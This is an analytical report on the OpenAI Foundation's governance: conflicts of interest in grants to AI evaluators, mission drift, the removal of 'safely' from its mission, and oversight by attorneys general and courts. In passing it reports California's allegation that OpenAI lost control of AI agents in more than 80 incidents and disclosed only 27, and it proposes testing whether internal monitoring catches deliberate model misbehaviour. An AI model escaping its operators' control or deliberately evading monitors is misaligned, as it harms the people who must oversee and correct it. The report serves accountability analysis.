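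The Foundation's AI resilience programme involves far more money. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba wrote that he was finalizing more than $130 million in grants, but he did not name the recipients. He called for "independent institutions to evaluate model safety", and Taylor had promised in March to support independent testing. The newsletter Sources reports that Zaremba spent more than a decade at the company before joining the Foundation. Not For Private Gain considers him a promising hire, and he knows the subject. But he may still own shares in the company, and some of the people he funds will judge the work of his former colleagues.

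The Foundation is not yet known to have funded a group that tests OpenAI's models, but its plans make such a grant likely. It has not published a policy on conflicts of interest in grantmaking.

### Screening a $50 million grant to an evaluator

Suppose a nonprofit institute spends $20 million a year testing AI models, including OpenAI's, and the Foundation is considering giving it $50 million over five years.

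The institute should apply through an open competition. If the company's managers could nominate it, they would favor testers they found easy to work with, so the Foundation should record and publish any contact with the managers about the grant. A competition takes months, which is a serious drawback if dangerous models are arriving quickly. It also fails if staff write the criteria to suit a group they have already chosen.

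The nine dual directors should take no part in the decision, which leaves Kolter and Christiano. Both have ties to organizations that test AI. METR grew out of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and Kolter co-founded Gray Swan AI, a company that looks for security weaknesses in models. If METR applied, Christiano would have to step aside too. The Foundation therefore needs an outside panel to score the applications, and the remaining directors should publicly explain any decision to reject its advice. Zaremba could brief the panel on technical questions but should not vote. Few people understand model testing and have no ties to AI companies, and some panel members may want Foundation grants themselves.

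At $10 million a year, the grant would provide a third of the institute's enlarged budget of $30 million. Opportunity Desk (2026) reports that the People-First AI Fund expects to give no more than 10% of an organization's annual budget. That limit would allow only $2 million a year on the institute's current budget. The smaller grant would leave the institute more independent but would not pay for much more testing.

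A better compromise is to commit the full $50 million at the start and fix the payment dates. The Foundation could stop payments only in cases of fraud, misuse of the money or loss of charitable status. It could not withhold money over an embarrassing report, but it would also have to keep paying if the institute's work was mediocre. The protection would weaken in the fourth year, when the institute began to think about renewal. The outside panel should therefore decide on renewal too, using criteria that the Foundation published with the original grant.

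The agreement should also require the company to keep paying for the tests it needs before a release, so that it can't use the grant to cut its own testing budget. The Foundation's money could pay for work the company would not commission, such as checking whether the company's internal monitoring catches deliberate misbehavior, and for the same tests on competitors' models. The two kinds of work may be hard to tell apart, so the Foundation should compare the company's spending on outside tests before and after the grant.

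The Foundation could also regrant the $50 million through an independent intermediary that chooses the evaluators. This would put some distance between the evaluators and the company. If the intermediary charged 5%, its fee would be $2.5 million. Some evaluators might still refuse the money. METR, for example, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, and it could reasonably apply the same rule to the Foundation.

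Existing intermediaries are also small. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its earlier gift, $50 million is about £37 million, more than the whole £27 million Alignment Project. A fund that got most of its money from the Foundation would have the same reason to please it as the institute would. An intermediary can also lose its independence. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a research fund of more than $10 million supported by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several philanthropies. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, managed the fund at first, but the forum, which those four companies founded, later took over. The Foundation's agreement with any intermediary should therefore name an independent successor.

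Whichever route it chooses, the Foundation should publish the grant agreement, the panel's members and the recusals within a month. The institute should disclose the funding in every report about OpenAI and every comment it sends to a regulator. This would directly address the hidden ties that *Hall of Mirrors* found, but it would fail if reports named only the intermediary. Disclosure would also lead some readers to discount accurate findings because of the funding.

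The grant agreement should also state that neither the Foundation nor the company can edit, delay or block a report. A reasonable exception is a short delay for details that would help an attacker, with an outside security expert deciding what to remove. But the institute needs access to the models, which the company controls under a separate contract. The company could cut off access after a harsh report without affecting the grant. To prevent this, the SSC should get the company to promise access for all five years, and only the SSC should be able to end it early. This would increase the risk that the company's secrets leak, and the company could still make access slow or incomplete.

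After two years, an outside reviewer could compare the institute's reports on OpenAI with its reports on competitors and with the work of evaluators who take no money from the industry. The comparison would be rough, because the models and tests would differ. If the institute repeatedly missed problems in OpenAI's models that the other evaluators found, the panel should not renew the grant.

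## Choosing programmes and noticing strategic drift

A grant that doesn't benefit the company can still be a poor choice for a charity whose mission is about AGI. Over time, many such grants could add up to strategic drift, a gradual change in an organization's real priorities that nobody openly decides on. In 2026 the Foundation expanded from one community fund to several large programmes, so the choices its directors make now will set its habits.

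### The programmes so far

| Programme | Head | Announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Life Sciences and Curing Diseases | Jacob Trefethen, from Coefficient Giving | $100 million for Alzheimer's disease; more than $125 million for open health data |
| AI Resilience | Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI | More than $130 million, still being finalized in June |
| Civil Society and Philanthropy | Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice president | $100 million for hepatitis C care |
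| Jobs and Economic Futures | None named by June | An initial $250 million |
| People-First AI Fund | No separate head named | $59.5 million for community groups and larger nonprofit projects |

The jobs programme has the largest announced sum, but in October the OpenAI Foundation listed only the first three as its priority programmes. Within a few weeks that autumn, it also announced projects on voice technology, city services, and weather and crop forecasts for small farmers. These projects may all be worthwhile, but a small staff can lose track of its priorities if it starts too many.

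The Alzheimer's programme covers five kinds of work: mapping the causes of the disease, designing drugs, sharing data, finding biological signs that help diagnosis, and testing drugs whose patents have expired. A medical charity with no interest in AI might sensibly fund all five, though Gizmodo found some "AI hypespeak" in the description, since four of the five items mention AI or allude to it.

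The data programme is more closely linked to AI. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes a grant to OpenADMET, which will build open datasets on how the body absorbs and distributes drugs, and run blinded competitions in which AI models predict results their developers have not seen. On the day the programme launched, a cancer center at the University of North Carolina announced $40 million from the Foundation for data that could improve personalized cancer vaccines (ABC7 San Francisco, *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research*, 2026). That money is probably part of the $125 million.

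Zaremba divides AI resilience into four areas: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, making AI models safe, and studying how AI affects young people. He told Sources that he was using a memoir of the campaign against smallpox as a guidebook. The organizers of that campaign could count cases every week and see where they were failing. AI resilience has no comparable number, because a year without an engineered pandemic may be due to good grants or to luck.

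### Is curing disease part of the mission?

Taylor reads the mission as both using AI to solve hard problems and preparing society for the harm AI could do. Health grants clearly belong to the first part. AGI can't benefit everyone unless somebody turns it into things people need, and most people would find a cure for dementia a more convincing benefit than a better chatbot.

Mahajan and Trefethen also argue that AI can find and check results in parts of mathematics without new observations, but usually needs more data in biology. Individual institutions may not have enough reason to pay for data that everyone can use. If this argument is right, better AI makes open datasets more valuable, and a charity that expects AGI should pay for them now.

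This argument is weaker for the hepatitis C project. Makanju points out in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy* that a highly effective cure has existed for more than a decade, yet two-thirds of Americans with the disease remain untreated. The grant goes to the Common Health Coalition, which aims to double cure rates, starting in Alabama, Illinois, Louisiana and Massachusetts. AI tools would search records for patients who have dropped out of care. That could well work, but hiring more nurses to phone these patients might work too, and a programme devoted to spreading AI may not compare the two.

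Critics can accept that these grants do good and still object that other funders could make them. The US government spends nearly $4 billion a year on research into Alzheimer's and related dementias, so $100 million would add less than 3% even if the Foundation spent it all in one year. The same sum would be nearly three times the budget of the Alignment Project, the British-led research fund that OpenAI supports. The Foundation is also the only charity that controls the company that makes ChatGPT. If it becomes a health funder that happens to own AI shares, it will leave the company to judge its own risks, which is roughly the division of labor that Taylor described in court.

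Zaremba writes in his essay that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on technical alignment, and that "we now believe it is only one part of the puzzle". The broader view may be sensible, since a perfectly obedient model could still help a criminal design a virus. But it could also become a reason to spend less on technical alignment, which is the hardest part and the most awkward for the company.

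Health spending would be drift only if it displaced work on AI's risks, and at present the Foundation has enough money for both. Good safety projects may be scarcer than money. The two causes compete more for the directors' attention than for funds, and health has an advantage because nobody at the company will object to health grants. Directors could check for displacement by asking whether Zaremba has had to turn down strong proposals for lack of money. If so, the health budget is too large or the total budget is too small.

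### What the Nonprofit Commission advised

Before the restructuring, OpenAI asked five outsiders how its charity should spend its money. They included the labor leader Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, who had run a large health foundation in California. Their group, the Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025), heard from more than 500 people and 100 organizations over three months and made ten recommendations that July.

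Most of the Commission's proposals concern power and community life more than medicine. It wanted a binding charter of values, an independent board, emergency money for struggling community groups, education about AI, and regional bodies to help choose grants. It also proposed term limits for grantmaking staff and a promise that the charity's executives would remain human. On safety, it asked for independent research and for outside groups to test AI systems by trying to make them fail.

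In a statement from OpenAI, its directors thanked the Commission for "valuable input" but did not commit to any of its recommendations. The clearest result was the People-First AI Fund, which resembles the emergency fund the Commission wanted, except that it focuses on AI. The Commission's report also mentions the hepatitis C project, but as work that OpenAI's staff had already begun, so the Commission deserves little credit for it. Zaremba's plans for independent testing fit the Commission's safety advice. The Foundation has not announced term limits or regional bodies with a say over grants.

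The Foundation had no duty to accept all of the Commission's advice. Some of it is too vague to carry out, and the Commission listened only to Americans, who are about 4% of the people OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit. But OpenAI lost a chance to explain its priorities when it asked for advice and then didn't answer it point by point. Its largest pledge, $25 billion for health and AI resilience, came three months later and differs considerably from what the Commission had emphasized.

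The Commission also wanted an independent report card on OpenAI and its competitors after a year. Nobody appears to have published one.

### How "safely" left the mission statement

American charities describe their mission in public tax returns. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, gives OpenAI's wording for each year, six versions in all.

| Tax year | Wording |
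|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; share plans openly |
| 2018–2019 | Drops the sentence about sharing plans openly |
| 2020 | Small changes |
| 2021 | OpenAI will "build general-purpose artificial intelligence" itself, and deploy safe AI responsibly |
| 2022–2023 | The AI should be one that "safely benefits humanity" |
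| 2024 | "Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

In this record, the word "safely" appears only for 2022 and 2023, not in every earlier filing as Gioino writes. But every earlier version mentioned safe AI, so the 2024 return was the first with no reference to safety. It also dropped the words about financial return. OpenAI filed it in late 2025, around the time it completed the restructuring.

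Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the change and interprets it as an explicit signal that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). He argues that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety if neither mission mentions it.

Gioino quotes OpenAI's answer that it had rephrased the mission and planned to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI", and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". The dates partly support this. OpenAI's Charter already used almost the same short wording in 2018, so the 2024 return brought the tax filings into line with what OpenAI had said elsewhere for years. The new wording is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI suddenly changed its goal in 2025.

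The mission line in a tax return also has little legal force, and staff can redraft it every year. The charity's legal purpose is in its certificate of incorporation, which the directors can change only by filing an amendment with the state of Delaware. The purpose in the 2015 certificate was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public. In 2020, OpenAI restated it as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, including through AI research, and added that the charity could support efforts to distribute the technology safely. Neither version contained the promise to be unconstrained by financial return, although the 2015 certificate ruled out private gain.

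Removing "safely" from a tax form therefore did not release anyone from a legal duty, and the restructuring agreements contain separate safety rules that the attorneys general can enforce. Ebrahim mentions these rules but seems to underrate them. His argument about the mission's breadth is stronger. Outsiders can recognize when a charity has failed to keep a promise to build safe AI, but a charity that promises to make AGI benefit everybody can defend almost any good deed, so its directors might drift a long way without contradicting their mission.

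### Why foundations find their mistakes late

An endowed foundation can fund a bad programme for ten years without losing its endowment, whereas a company that sells a bad product loses customers and a government that runs a bad programme may lose an election. Grantees know the most about what is going wrong, but they want the next grant and so may be reluctant to criticise the foundation. In an anonymous survey that the Gates Foundation published in 2010, many grantees said that its strategy was unclear and its decisions confusing, which few of them would have said in a meeting with their programme officer.

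The Gates Foundation is a useful example because it has been unusually willing to publish its failures. Between 2000 and 2008 it spent about $2 billion on American high schools, much of it to create small ones. Small schools were common among the best performers, which seemed to show that size mattered. In *The Most Dangerous Equation* (2007), the statistician Howard Wainer explained why this was misleading. The standard error of a school's average score, which measures how far chance moves it, is:

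σ / √n

Here σ is the spread of individual scores and n is the number of pupils tested. The average score of a school with 100 pupils will vary by chance four times as much as that of a school with 1,600. Small schools will therefore be overrepresented at both ends of any ranking. Wainer found this among 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania, where the 50 smallest were 3% of the total but made up 12% of the top 50 and 18% of the bottom 50.

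In his 2009 annual letter, Bill Gates admitted that many of the small schools had not improved results significantly, and the foundation moved on. But Howard Bloom and Rebecca Unterman later studied New York's small schools, where lotteries had decided many of the places, and found in *Can Small High Schools of Choice Improve Educational Prospects for Disadvantaged Students?* (2014) that the schools raised graduation rates by about nine percentage points. The foundation may therefore have expanded the idea on weak evidence and dropped it before better evidence arrived. The New York schools had other advantages besides size, so it is hard to know what the foundation should have kept.

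The Gates Foundation's next large effort in education was to measure teachers' performance and use the results to hire, train, pay and dismiss them. Three school districts and four groups of charter schools took part from 2009. The programme cost $575 million, of which the foundation paid $212 million and public budgets much of the rest. *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (2018), an evaluation by Stecher and colleagues at the research institute RAND, found that the programme had not achieved its goals for students, particularly poor and minority students. To its credit, the foundation paid for the evaluation and accepted its publication. But the final results came nine years after the programme began, when the schools had already changed how they treated thousands of teachers.

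The third case is about a large funder's effect on a field. In a memo that The New York Times reported in 2008, Arata Kochi, who led the World Health Organization's malaria programme, complained that Gates Foundation money was narrowing research. The foundation then provided roughly a quarter of the world's malaria research funding. Kochi wrote that leading scientists had become a "cartel", because their funding was linked and each had a reason to protect the others' work. He also wrote that independent reviewers were becoming hard to find.

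This was one official's complaint, and he had his own interest in the WHO's influence. One idea he resisted, giving preventive drugs to infants, later became WHO policy. Gates money also paid for a great deal of research that nobody else would have funded. Still, the mechanism he described is plausible, and it could operate faster in AI safety, a much smaller field than malaria research. If Zaremba's programme came to fund half the people qualified to judge its strategy, he would have trouble finding anyone to tell him the strategy was wrong.

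### Rob Reich's objection and his defense

The political theorist Rob Reich considers this lack of correction a democratic problem as well as a practical one. In *Just Giving* (2018), he argues that big foundations turn private wealth into power over public matters, with help from the tax system, and that citizens can't vote their directors out. No donor took a tax deduction for the OpenAI Foundation's shares, but the rest of Reich's objection applies especially strongly to the foundation, because its directors choose which diseases and social policies to fund and also supervise a technology that a billion people use.

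Reich still thinks that foundations can be justified in a democracy. Companies need a return and politicians need results before the next election, so neither likes slow or risky experiments. The freedom from correction that makes foundations dangerous also lets them spend fifteen years on an experiment that may fail. Voters and governments can then decide whether to adopt what works.

This defense depends on how a foundation behaves. It suits an open dataset, or a trial of hepatitis C care that other states can copy, provided that the Foundation publishes its failures as fully as its successes. It suits the Foundation as a whole less well, because directors who expect AGI within a few years can't be patient about everything. They can still take risks, but they will need to learn from failures in months rather than the years allowed for in Reich's model.

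### Mission drift in mixed organizations

The OpenAI Foundation also has a problem that the Gates Foundation does not, because it owns part of a business. Ebrahim, Julie Battilana and Johanna Mair studied this problem in *The Governance of Social Enterprises* (2014). They define mission drift as losing sight of a social purpose in the effort to earn revenue. They also distinguish integrated organizations, which sell to the people they exist to help, as when a bank lends to the poor, from differentiated ones, which sell to one group and spend the proceeds on another.

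An integrated organization may drift by raising its prices or turning to richer customers. A differentiated one may drift because its managers become preoccupied with the business that funds everything else. In both cases, managers can measure profit much more easily than social good, and investors have more power than beneficiaries to complain. Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair therefore make the board responsible for monitoring both financial and social performance.

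OpenAI is exposed to both kinds of drift. Its paying users are part of the humanity it promises to benefit, so the company can cite its sales as evidence that the mission is succeeding. The Foundation spends the proceeds on people who may never use ChatGPT, which can make its grants look like all of OpenAI's charitable work.

Compartamos, a Mexican lender to poor women, shows that strategic drift can sound reasonable. It began as a charity in 1990 and later became a company. In 2007 its owners sold 30% of the shares to the public for more than $450 million. The founding charity was the largest shareholder. In *CGAP Reflections on the Compartamos Initial Public Offering* (2007), Richard Rosenberg calculated that borrowers were paying interest of more than 80% a year. Compartamos's defenders replied, correctly, that high profits attracted capital and that the lender had grown from about 60,000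 borrowers to more than 600,000. Rosenberg worried that the owners, including a charity, gained from rates poor borrowers had to pay, and that nobody in the transaction represented the borrowers.

### A yearly drift check

The Foundation's directors could look for drift once a year in four kinds of record. Published information is enough for a rough first attempt.

A board should start with spending. The grants and plans in the table of programmes add up to about $765 million, though this total mixes approved grants with announced intentions, and some of the sums are minimums. Counted by department, life sciences has 29% of the total, AI resilience 17%, jobs 33%, civil society 13% and the community fund 8%. But the hepatitis C project is also a health grant, and including it would raise health's share from 29% to about 43%. Zaremba considers the economic effects of AI part of resilience in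 the broad sense, and adding jobs would raise resilience from 17% to about 50%. A board could therefore make its spending on AI's risks look about three times as large without changing any grants. To prevent this, it should choose its categories before the year begins and keep them.

It should also publish the figure for model safety alone. If Zaremba divided the $130 million equally among his four areas, which is only a guess, model safety would get about $33 million, or 4% of everything announced. Directors might have good reasons for so low a share, such as a lack of good applicants, but they should have to state them. They could do the same for geography, since the hepatitis C project and the community fund, worth about $160 million together, are confined to the United States.

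The Foundation's refusals may be better evidence of drift than its grants, because a programme that has drifted still funds worthwhile projects. Outsiders know that about 2,800 applicants to the first community fund were unsuccessful, but not why. An outside panel could read a random sample of 100 refusals across all programmes, without publishing names, and look for patterns. Suppose it found that staff had rejected eight of ten proposals to study harm from chatbots, but only half of the proposals to use chatbots in clinics. The difference might reflect quality, and ten cases are too few to prove anything, but the board would have reason to look more closely at those decisions.

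The third record should list decisions that cost the company money. For 2026, it might include the pause in training after the Hugging Face incident, if the Foundation had any part in it, and any delay that the SSC requested. Each entry should include whether the company's managers opposed the decision, since one they would have made anyway reveals little about the Foundation's priorities. A single year without entries may only mean that nothing went wrong, but several such years, while the company grew and released more powerful models, would suggest that the Foundation had become the grantmaker that Taylor described.

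Finally, outsiders should review each large programme against a goal the Foundation set in advance. The hepatitis C project has such a goal, to double cure rates, but it will also need comparison states. Suppose, using invented numbers, a state cured 1,000 people in the year before the project and 2,000 in the project's third year. If cures in similar states without the project rose from 1,000 to 1,600 over the same period, the project probably accounts for about 400 of the extra 1,000 cures.

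RAND's evaluation is a good model of independence but too slow for a charity that expects AGI soon. The hepatitis C reviewers could report after eighteen months, and the Foundation could decide now what result would make it change course. It could also ask some clinics to use the new AI tools and others to spend the same money on staff. It should wait for the results of this comparison before closing the project, to avoid the mistake the Gates Foundation may have made with small schools. If the clinics with more staff cured more patients, the Foundation would have to decide whether it was willing to pay for nurses.

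## Reporting to the public and answering to attorneys general and courts

OpenAI declares in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, sets this beside similar promises from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. People who are owed a fiduciary duty can normally enforce it themselves, but humanity has to rely on a few public officials. For example, if clinics that hired nurses cured more hepatitis C patients than clinics that used AI tools, and the Foundation kept paying for the tools anyway, patients, doctors and taxpayers could complain, but almost none of them could take the directors to court.

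### Who can act against a charity

A charity's own directors are the first check on it. They can investigate, dismiss managers and change course, and an outvoted director may be able to sue the others. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), California's Supreme Court let a minority of a charity's trustees sue the majority. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), it held that a director who loses her seat during such a case can continue it. These rulings could matter to Kolter or Christiano if the nine dual directors overrode them, although OpenAI could argue that Delaware law applies because the charity incorporated there.

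The IRS can tax excessive payments to insiders and revoke a charity's exemption, but it has no authority over the safety of AI models. It also examines few charities. The US Government Accountability Office (2014), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations*, found that the share of exempt organizations the IRS examined fell from 0.81% in 2011 to 0.71% in 2013. Anyone can send the IRS a complaint, but tax confidentiality prevents the agency from telling them what it did in response.

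State attorneys general are the charity's main supervisors. They can demand documents, sue to recover misused money and ask a judge to remove directors. Delaware's attorney general has authority because OpenAI incorporated there, and California's because the charity operates and holds assets there.

Courts usually don't let members of the public sue a charity like the OpenAI Foundation because it has about eight billion beneficiaries. If each of them could sue, the Foundation might spend its money on lawyers, and two judges might give its directors conflicting orders. Courts sometimes make an exception for a small group with a special interest, such as the residents of a home that a charity plans to close, but "all of humanity" is not a small group. California's attorney general can also let a private person sue in the state's name, but keeps control of the case.

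This rule is sensible if the attorney general has the time and the will to act. Attorneys general in most states are short of time. Lott, Boris and colleagues found in *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (2016) that state charity offices nationwide had the equivalent of about 355 full-time staff, an average of seven per state and one for every 3,000 or so charities. Delaware had to hire outside lawyers and a bank to review OpenAI's restructuring.

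Supervision seems to make a difference where it exists. In *Constraining Managers without Owners* (2015), Desai and Yetman compared state laws and found that charitable spending was higher in states with stronger rules for detecting misconduct. Those states may differ in other ways, so the study can't prove that the rules caused the higher spending.

### What the restructuring agreements let the states do

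The agreements give both attorneys general more information than they would get from an ordinary charity. The California Attorney General's memorandum has the more detailed terms.

| Paragraph | What it requires | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | The company reports publicly, at least once a year, on progress toward its mission | No required contents, due date or outside check |
| 18 | Members of the Foundation board's Mission & Strategy Committee are available to meet the state twice a year, and the company's senior staff every quarter | The public does not learn what they discuss |
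| 19 | The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new company mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside California | The state gets a warning, not a veto |
| 20 | The Foundation repays the state's reasonable costs of reviewing those changes, including experts | No money for routine supervision |
| 24 | The Superior Court in San Francisco settles disputes | No fixed penalty for a breach |
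| 27 | The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing | A future attorney general could agree to end it without a judge's approval |

Twenty-one days is short compared with the year and a half that Bonta said his office had spent on the restructuring (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). But the state has some protection, because the 21 days start only when the Foundation has supplied all the material facts. If Bonta then objected to a change, he would still have to persuade a judge to stop it.

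The memorandum is between the attorney general and the Foundation. The company has to write the public reports and supply the staff, but it is not a party. If the company published nothing, California's obvious defendant would be the Foundation, and a judge could order the Foundation to use its power over the company's directors, which would be an indirect way to get a report. Regulators often avoid disputes over enforcement by setting a fixed penalty for each day of delay, but this memorandum does not include one.

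The public also has no right to read the contracts behind the promises. California receives the SSC's contract with the company, but neither side has to publish it, so outsiders can't tell whether the company has broken it.

California's greatest leverage may be in the conditions of the deal. Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material fact. If it later turned out that OpenAI had hidden one, he could try to reopen the restructuring. But the company has raised more than $130 billion since the deal, and a judge would be reluctant to undo a transaction that so many investors had relied on.

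### A review of twenty commitments

When the restructuring closed, Not For Private Gain listed five signs of good faith to watch for over the following year and quoted Bonta's promise to keep "a close eye on OpenAI". In September 2026 it published a review of 20 commitments in the agreements. The review's five signatories work for Encode and Legal Advocates, which OpenAI had subpoenaed. They call the restructuring "a major loss for the public". They had no inside access and relied on the agreements, the trial transcript, OpenAI's announcements and press reports.

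| Rating | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California; the Charter still online |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorneys general; training for dual directors |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Conflict of interest policies and independent committees |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule; resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |
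| To be determined | 2 | A second Foundation-only director; the annual report |

The reviewers could confirm only a quarter of the commitments from a year of public evidence. "Presumed compliant" means that they saw no sign of a breach, but some breaches would have been hard for them to see. For example, only the people in Bonta's office would have known if OpenAI had skipped every meeting with them.

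The three worst ratings seem too harsh as legal judgments. The reviewers doubt that the company followed the mission-only rule, mainly because of the Hugging Face incident. But directors can make a terrible safety decision without thinking about profit, and it is not known whether the decision in that incident reached them. The reviewers also apply a stricter test of independence than the agreements, which let the company's board decide whether a director is independent.

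The rating on resources doesn't show who is at fault, because the services agreement is secret. The company broke its promise if it refused a request from the Foundation for oversight staff, but the Foundation is at fault if it never asked.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, which other critics of the company published around the anniversary, has since accepted that Christiano's appointment met one of the two undecided items, the requirement for a second separate director, "but just barely". This report card comes from opponents and does not grade competitors, so it is not the one that OpenAI's advisory commission had asked for.

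### The company's first annual report

The other undecided item is the company's public report on its mission. Delaware's statute requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years, and the PBC can keep that statement private. Claims Journal (2026) overstates this requirement when it says every PBC must issue a yearly report to shareholders and the public. The public's right to a yearly report on OpenAI comes from California's paragraph 17.

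Not For Private Gain expected the first report around late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. It is unclear whether the company has published it. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed a community safety report on 30 October and a tool for stopping AI workloads on 9 November, and its *Global Affairs* page had posts on data centers and the electricity grid in early November. Judging by their titles, none of these appears to be a yearly account of the mission.

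The company could also argue that it is not late, because "at least annually" might mean by the first anniversary or at some point in each calendar year. The company could even claim that its many posts on safety together "demonstrate its progress toward its mission", since the memorandum does not say what a report is. This argument would be weak, because readers would have to assemble the report themselves and the company would have chosen every topic. But a judge would find little in the memorandum's text to justify rejecting it.

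A delayed report may have an innocent explanation. American securities law restricts promotional statements by a company that is about to sell shares to the public, and lawyers for such a company tend to be cautious. But the law normally allows regular factual information, so a planned listing would be a better reason to limit the report to facts than to not publish it.

### Musk v. Altman: what a private lawsuit can do

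Elon Musk came closest to enforcing the charity's purpose without a state's help. He co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million, left its board in 2018 and now runs a competitor. He sued in federal court in 2024. By the time of the trial, his two main claims were that OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust by turning his gifts into a business and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

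Donors normally can't sue over a gift unless they attached conditions to it. OpenAI also argued that Musk had no standing because much of his money had reached it through other charities. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the case go to trial, reasoning that a stricter rule would leave many charitable gifts with no one to enforce them.

Musk was allowed to argue his case, but the jury rejected his $150 billion lawsuit in May, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. He lost apparently because he had sued too late, and he said he would appeal. A ruling about lateness would leave open whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed the charity. It would not necessarily prevent California from suing either, since state law gives its attorney general ten years to bring many claims over charitable assets.

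The public still learned a good deal from the case. Testimony provided most of what outsiders know about the SSC's two formal delays, as well as Taylor's description of the nonprofit as a grantmaker. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, documents from the case also revealed deals between OpenAI and companies in which its leaders hold shares. The largest was a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo had stakes. These stakes do not prove that the price was unfair, but D'Angelo is a director of the Foundation, and its beneficiaries should have been able to learn of his stake without a billionaire's lawsuit.

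Private enforcement also has drawbacks. Few people can afford a case like this, and those who can often want something for themselves. Bonta declined to join Musk's suit in 2025, partly because he doubted it served the public. A competitor's lawyers will choose the issues that hurt the defendant most, which may not be those that matter most to the charity's mission.

### The state lawsuits of 2026

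People who have suffered harm themselves can sue without any special right to do so. A parent can sue the company if ChatGPT injured their child, but can't sue the Foundation for neglecting its mission. States can bring similar cases for the public under consumer protection law, and several did in 2026.

Florida acted first, suing OpenAI and its chief executive in June. The 83-page complaint accused them of ignoring safety warnings and putting children at risk (SiliconANGLE, *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In August, after the Hugging Face incident, 15 states jointly demanded more openness from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026).

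Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). They claim that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for the young, and that the chatbot fed users' delusions and sometimes aided those considering suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has built protections for different ages and wants to work with the states. The cases overlap with OpenAI's promise in the restructuring agreements to reduce risks to teenagers. Only two states can enforce that promise, but every state has a consumer protection law.

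California's own suit followed on 16 November, and it is the most important for the Foundation. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he claims OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

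OpenAI denies that it has been secretive. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), its spokesperson said the company had published technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. He added that every major AI lab had found the same problem. That is a fair point about the technology, but it doesn't address the charge that OpenAI withheld most of its incidents. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but Bonta says OpenAI refused to give his office enough detail to find out.

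If he is right, the regular meetings under paragraph 18 did not provide the "timely information about its operations" that OpenAI promised. The state says it got little more than blog posts and redacted messages, even after it issued subpoenas.

Bonta sued under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not charity law. He has not explained why, but one practical reason is that winning under charity law would probably require evidence of what the Foundation's directors knew and did. Unfair competition law also provides for penalties, which the memorandum does not. The complaint's opening pages therefore treat the Foundation as one half of "OpenAI" and do not address whether it failed to supervise the other half. That question may still come up when the state's lawyers demand documents, because the SSC's papers would show what the committee knew.

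### Who pays when a charity loses

Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, plus restitution and any profits from the alleged misconduct. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If a judge counted 80 incidents once for each defendant, the penalties would come to $400,000. If the judge instead counted each misled user in California, and there were five million, the maximum would be $12.5 billion for each defendant. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

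Any money the Foundation pays will come out of funds for medical research, AI safety and community groups, so the attorney general would be taking funds they are supposed to protect. The charity's loss depends heavily on which defendant pays. If the company paid a $1 billion penalty, the Foundation would lose roughly $220 million through its 22% stake, and other shareholders would bear the rest. The charity would lose the full $1 billion if it paid the penalty itself, while investors who had profited from the risky tests would lose nothing.

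The states should therefore seek money from the company but mainly changes in conduct from the Foundation. A judge could order the Foundation to hire oversight staff or appoint more separate directors. When directors misuse charitable money, the traditional remedy is to make them repay it. In 2019 a New York judge ordered Donald Trump to pay $2 million for misusing his foundation, and the money went to other charities. Musk likewise said before his trial that any award should go to OpenAI's charity.

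If the Foundation were exempt from every penalty, its directors could ignore the law without consequences. But a fine on the Foundation would only embarrass them, because the money isn't theirs. They would probably worry more about losing their seats.

### A report that a stranger could check

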